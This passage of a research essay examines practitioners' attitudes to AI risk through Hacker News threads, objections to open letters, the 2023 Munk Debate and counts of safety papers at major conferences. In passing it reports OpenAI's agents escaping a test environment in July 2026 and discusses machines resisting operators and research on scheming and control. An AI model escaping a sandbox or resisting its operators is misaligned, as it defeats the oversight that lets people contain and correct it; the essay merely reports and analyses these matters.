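It is unclear what the negative stories were negative about. Perkel described one popular essay as "pretty negative", but a user who read it found that its main question was whether readers wanted the future that AI's promoters described as inevitable. Another user complained that even a polite question counts as negative on Hacker News. Critical stories might be about danger, bad products, overvalued companies or too much AI news, and only those about danger would indicate growing concern about risk.

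Criticism is also normal on the site. Dubach (2026) analysed 32,000 posts on all subjects in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* and found that nearly 65% were negative. This makes it hard to present the 42% for AI as unusual hostility. However, the two figures come from different classifiers and different selections of stories, so they do not show that AI gets a kinder reception than other subjects.

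Dubach also found that negative posts earned an average of 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. Votes determine which posts people see, so the front page is more critical than submissions as a whole. It is unclear whether readers reward criticism or whether controversial subjects attract both criticism and votes. Users' own impressions don't settle the question, since in the discussion of Perkel's analysis one person was sure that criticising AI led to downvotes and another was equally sure that praising it did.

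The readership may have changed too. Castillo's *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up* found that the share of stories linking to arXiv papers fell rapidly within a few months. Researchers may have been leaving the site, or other AI news may have crowded out their papers. Newcomers could also raise the negative share of posts about AI without any regular user changing their mind. If they wrote a third of these posts and 72% of theirs were negative, the share would rise from 27% to 42%. It seems unlikely that so many newcomers arrived in half a year, so some regulars probably did become more critical, though not necessarily more afraid.

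### The same objections in 2023 and 2026

Reading discussions shows what people objected to, which avoids some of the problems with sentiment scores. As AI improved, one might expect critics to stop saying that the models were too weak to be dangerous and to object instead on the grounds of motives, jobs and enforcement. A search for copies or contemporary descriptions of discussions about the open letters found only a small convenience sample. It includes nothing from r/MachineLearning and no thread about SB 1047, so it can show that someone raised an objection at a certain date, but not how common that objection was among researchers.

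| Objection | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is hype | Yes | – | Yes |
| Supporters have commercial motives | Yes | Yes, the most common | Yes |
| Nobody could enforce limits | Yes | – | Yes |
| The text ignores lost jobs | – | – | Yes |

A dash means only that the objection does not appear in this sample. Even so, the first three objections all date from 2023, and people were still describing the danger as hype in 2026. This gives little evidence that one kind of objection replaced another.

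The discussion of the pause letter with the most identifiable participants took place on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. The first message, *Open letter urging to pause AI*, argued that it was time to "pause and reflect" when hundreds of experts were sounding the alarm. Georg Rehm, a principal researcher at the German AI research centre DFKI according to his signature in a message quoted by Young (2023), called the letter "nothing but hype". In a reply titled *Interesting Re*, another participant compared waiting for peer-reviewed evidence with waiting for proof of a minefield before telling one's family to keep out. They disagreed about who had to prove their case, and commenters on Hacker News were still disagreeing about this three years later.

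People who suspected the motives behind warnings about AI did not always dismiss the risks. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* accepted that the pause letter was right about several dangers, including a loss of control, but accused its supporters of commercial motives. Two months later, a participant in the forum discussion *Statement on AI Extinction* reported that the first two comments in the Hacker News thread about that statement, and the most common objection, concerned regulatory capture by AI companies. The participant added that many users disagreed and that the debate was surprisingly good. This was one supporter's impression from early in the thread, and the order of comments could have changed later.

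The same supporter replied that most signatories were academics, who had no company to protect. Another participant pointed out that professors might also benefit, since a warning about extinction can distract from problems they contribute to and could help solve.

The Hacker News thread on *Pacing the Frontier*, from 28 July 2026, is much better documented. The site does not show comments' vote counts, but it generally ranks popular comments higher. The top comment supported the statement and called the rest of the discussion discouraging. The commenter wanted people to debate what an agreement should contain and how to enforce it, instead of dismissing the companies' leaders as selfish.

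Many people who replied questioned the signatories' motives. Some thought employees wanted to protect the value of their shares before a stock market listing, or that large companies wanted rules that developers of open models could not afford to follow. One defender said that people who build a technology rarely warn against it, but that the scientists who built the atomic bomb did, and most people consider their fears justified. Someone replied that those scientists did not own shares that could make them rich.

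O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who had signed the statement, answered such accusations two days later in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He believed that every signatory he knew was sincere, and suspected that some critics looked for hidden motives because the alternative was disturbing. His account is better evidence than an anonymous comment, but it covers only the people he knows. Neither his theory about the critics nor their theories about him show whether AI is dangerous.

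The argument about enforcement became more detailed between 2023 and 2026. On a forum popular with safety specialists, an early critic of the pause letter argued that nobody could stop people from training a model like GPT-4 on ordinary graphics chips, and that the threat of a law might make them hurry. Someone replied that large companies could still agree not to train much bigger models. In 2026, critics added that AI research happens in buildings that look like other data centres, and that a country that secretly broke an agreement could gain a permanent advantage. Supporters answered that advanced chips come from a few suppliers, so they can be tracked. They also cited the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the temporary halt to some genetic engineering in the 1970s.

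Both sides made concessions about biological weapons. One user rejected most arguments for restricting AI but, knowing little biology, accepted that the argument about biological weapons might be valid. Others replied that making a weapon depends more on materials and laboratory skill than on information. They cited a 1960s American experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a workable nuclear bomb, and argued that governments should therefore control materials. Another user replied that AI might let one expert do what had previously required a team, but still considered the existing restrictions on Anthropic's models ridiculous.

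Some users still doubted AI's abilities. One thought that language models were reaching diminishing returns far short of general intelligence, and another that they could not reason about physical space. A third user replied with a homemade test in which a model must describe a wrestling match move by move without including anything physically impossible, and reported that the newest model had outlasted its human opponent. METR's later finding that models can complete much longer tasks also counts against the claim of diminishing returns, but a sceptic who defines intelligence differently could accept the finding and remain unconvinced.

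Commenters raised the threat to jobs in two ways. One critic accused the signatories of warning about AI that escapes human control while ignoring software developers, especially foreign workers who could lose both their jobs and their right to stay in the United States. Others thought many programmers refused to take AI's progress seriously because it threatened the skill that gave them their status. If so, programmers who fear for their jobs may be both more hostile to AI and less willing to believe it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

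## Conference debates and what researchers chose to publish

Most forum users are anonymous, but researchers debate and publish under their own names. In a debate, they have to respond to opponents who know the field. Their papers show what they spend months working on, a far greater commitment than signing a letter.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the extinction statement, four researchers debated in Toronto whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute and is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". Tegmark does research at MIT but also leads the Future of Life Institute, so he spoke partly as a campaigner.

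Von Wendt (2023) recounts in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. The first reported result was 61% in favour, which the organisers later updated to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

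Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the *net* change. The result would have been the same if 10% of the audience had moved towards the sceptics and 7% had moved away from them. It is also unclear how many people voted by email. If 500 did, and they were typical of the audience, the margin of error would be about four points, which is more than the swing.

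The audience was the public, in a sold-out concert hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), so the vote does not measure practitioners' views. A comment under von Wendt's post, apparently by Bengio, is slightly more useful. It describes a show of hands on superhuman AI among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety, and reports probabilities of 10% to 50%. But the poll was informal, a famous colleague conducted it, and it did not ask about catastrophe.

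### What the debaters conceded

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four debaters shortly before they went on stage and asked which of the other side's arguments they took most seriously (The Hub, 2023). Mitchell called the misuse of AI by bad actors "the only plausible one". LeCun said he had thought a lot about how to design safe AI, and called language models such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe". Tegmark did not name an opposing argument. Bengio conceded elsewhere in his interview that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself.

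LeCun and Bengio also agreed that current systems lacked something essential to human-level intelligence, but they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. LeCun compared the demand for safe human-level AI to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before engineers had developed them. He expected AI engineers to start with weaker systems in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to make them more capable step by step, and not to build any system they could not make safe. Bengio answered this kind of argument by saying that preparation takes decades, as climate change has shown, so it should start whether superhuman AI is three years away or thirty.

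Later events have tested LeCun's side of the argument more than Bengio's. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, so sandboxes are less secure than he assumed. But the company could learn from that failure before building more capable systems, which is how he expected AI to become safe. He also predicted that language models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years, and with about eighteen months left, they still dominate the field. That makes it more important that he conceded the result would be unsafe if scaling up such models did lead to human-level intelligence.

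LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about whether intelligent machines would seek control. LeCun argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, whereas orangutans have no such desire. This argument addresses the fear that machines would have human ambitions, but not Bengio's concern about instrumental convergence, which could lead a machine to resist its operators without wanting to dominate anybody. LeCun's better argument was that engineers choose a machine's objectives and can make it subservient. But this requires engineers to specify what they want, and Bengio doubted that they could.

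On misuse, LeCun argued that well-meaning people far outnumber attackers and have more money, so they will have more powerful AI. He cited the use of AI to remove terrorist propaganda from social media. Three years later, in the dispute over open weights, Dario Amodei argued the opposite about biology. Mitchell argued instead that society is resilient because its institutions and technologies put many obstacles in an attacker's way. She accepted that AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and disrupt economies, but thought none of this would threaten humanity's existence.

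Mitchell, one of the strongest sceptics of extinction risk from AI, was nevertheless "very optimistic" about governments' attempts to regulate the technology. Tegmark, one of the best-known advocates of a pause, also welcomed regulation. He wanted AI companies to persuade outside experts that a product was safe before selling it, as drug companies must, though Mitchell did not endorse that proposal.

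One of von Wendt's readers, who had sided with LeCun and Mitchell, moved towards Bengio after the debate because the sceptics had only made points the reader already knew and agreed with. The reader thought Bengio made some good points, including that language models had worked better than most people expected, but that Tegmark had relied on straw men and appeals to authority. This is only one person's reaction, but it fits Gates's reading study, in which researchers preferred technical arguments to philosophical ones.

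### Policy at the main conferences

Research conferences also publish arguments about policy. Since 2024, ICML has had a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, and NeurIPS has a call for them on its *2026 Conference* page. Reviewers accept a position paper if they think it deserves discussion, whether or not they agree with its conclusion. A paper that argues for strict regulation is therefore good evidence of its authors' views but not of the conference's.

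Such arguments make up a tiny part of the main programme. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language and three on AI ethics. Only 140 of the papers were mainly about regulation and standards, and another 21 were mainly about policy for advanced AI. Together they make up about one paper in 430, even with the ethics conferences included. Conference papers are a poorer source for practitioners' views on regulation than the open letters and the fight over SB 1047.

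Workshops, which Silva did not count, leave more room for argument. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 conference and tried to balance research areas, applications and theory (NeurIPS, 2026). The number of safety workshops therefore depends partly on what the organisers consider a good balance, so it does not directly measure researchers' interest.

### The growth of safety papers

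Silva's figures show rapid growth in safety research, most of it after ChatGPT:

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A subject's share of papers is a better measure of its popularity than its number of papers because the whole field has grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a subject could have ten times as many papers without increasing its share. In Silva's data, the number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while their share grew about 13-fold.

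Safety research was already growing before ChatGPT. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and finds that many of the papers were about safe reinforcement learning, in which a system must learn by trial and error without doing damage. Both count papers, so some of this growth reflects the expansion of AI research.

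In ESPAI, most of the rise in support for safety research came before ChatGPT, but the share of safety papers was still below 1% in 2022 and did not rise sharply until 2024. Research takes time, so the earlier change in opinion may have contributed to the later papers. But it does not easily explain why the share stayed low for years and then rose so quickly, so something else probably changed too. ESPAI's published results end in 2023, so they do not show whether opinion changed further in 2024 or 2025.

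### How the definition changes the share

Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva counted bias and privacy as ethics, and put robustness in narrower systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate category for reliability.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety more broadly, including robustness and work on making models' decisions explainable. Silva found 4,317 papers that both studies had classified, so the effect of the definition can be calculated on identical papers:

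| Definition of safety | Papers | Share of the 4,317 |
|---|---|---|
| Silva's safety category | About 680 | 16% |
| Silva's safety and reliability categories | About 1,510 | 35% |
| Roytburg and Miller's safety category | 1,882 | 44% |
| The same, plus explainability | 2,226 | 52% |

These percentages are much higher than 6.4% because Roytburg and Miller had already selected papers about safety or ethics. The share more than triples depending on the definition used. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva classified only 27% as safety. Silva classified another 31% as reliability, 10% as ethics and 32% as general machine learning, often because words such as "conservative" or "safe" had a different technical meaning.

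The growth can disappear when the topic is defined broadly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, explainability and safety. In 2025 these made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general machine learning conferences. The report describes this share as flat since 2019, although it had recently fallen at AAAI. Within that total, papers on security and safety more than doubled, from 276 in 2023 to 641 in 2025, while Silva's count rose eightfold. Silva also included language conferences and much of the research on interpretability, which examines how models work internally. A keyword list may also miss new terms such as "jailbreak".

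Both counts show the fastest growth in 2024, so that finding does not depend on one definition. Silva's exact numbers are less certain. A second language model's labels matched the original ones 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper for closer reading, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough to the paper for it to count.

### Changed beliefs, new funding or new labels

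Work on testing and constraining language models accounted for roughly three fifths of the growth in safety papers between 2020 and 2025. Papers on attacks, defences, alignment training or evaluations of dangerous behaviour rose from about six of 34 safety papers in 2020 to about 770 of 1,282 in 2025. Companies need this work to sell chatbots that follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so researchers could take it up without fearing that AI would cause human extinction.

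Fear of catastrophe does not seem to have been the main cause of the growth, because few papers covered the dangers specific to it. Silva found only 28 in six years, or 1.3% of safety papers, on controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Research on the theory of intelligent agents, which was central to early work on existential risk, fell from 18% of safety papers to under 1% because newcomers worked on other subjects. The number of papers on the theory barely changed, from about six to about eight.

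The 28 papers understate how much research exists on those dangers, because Silva excluded preprints and company reports, where safety specialists publish much of their work. That exclusion partly helps in judging practitioners' views. But researchers may also work on interpretability and methods for supervising advanced AI because they fear losing control of it, even if their abstracts don't say so. The topics therefore show that most of the growth could have happened without a change in beliefs, but not that beliefs stayed the same.

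Some of the growth also comes from the rules for classifying papers. Silva counted attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and language models in 2025 would therefore have moved into safety without changing methods or opinions. Silva also classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so adding a sentence about safety to an abstract could affect the count. Silva reduced this problem by excluding papers that treated safety as a side issue, but a well-written abstract could still make an old project look like a safety project.

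New funding is harder to assess because neither Silva nor Stanford HAI recorded who paid for the research. Researchers often name their funders in a paper's acknowledgements, so someone could check whether the growth came from safety grants. Tracking individual researchers would be even more informative. If most of those who published safety papers in 2025 had worked on robustness before ChatGPT, that would suggest they had changed subjects within the field. If they had come from unrelated areas, changed beliefs or new money would be more likely explanations.

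### Safety and research on present harms

Critics have argued that talk about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Research on those harms still grew. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety papers did not outnumber ethics papers until 2025. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%, so the critics may be right about the venues where most practitioners publish. These figures cannot establish that safety research caused the fall.

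Silva is concerned with racism against Black people and argues that the field has defined it as a matter of bias and not of safety. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva acknowledges that this result comes partly from the study's definitions, which assign most work on bias to ethics. But Silva also checked the vocabulary of 254 papers about race separately, and only three described the harm in terms of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters or alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English appeared as ethics research, although work on improving those same methods can count as safety.

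The two groups also seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their network were within either safety or ethics. This split resembles the public quarrel over the pause letter, but researchers in any speciality mostly write with others in it, so it is not evidence of hostility. Half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, which means many researchers were less committed to one side than the quarrel suggests.
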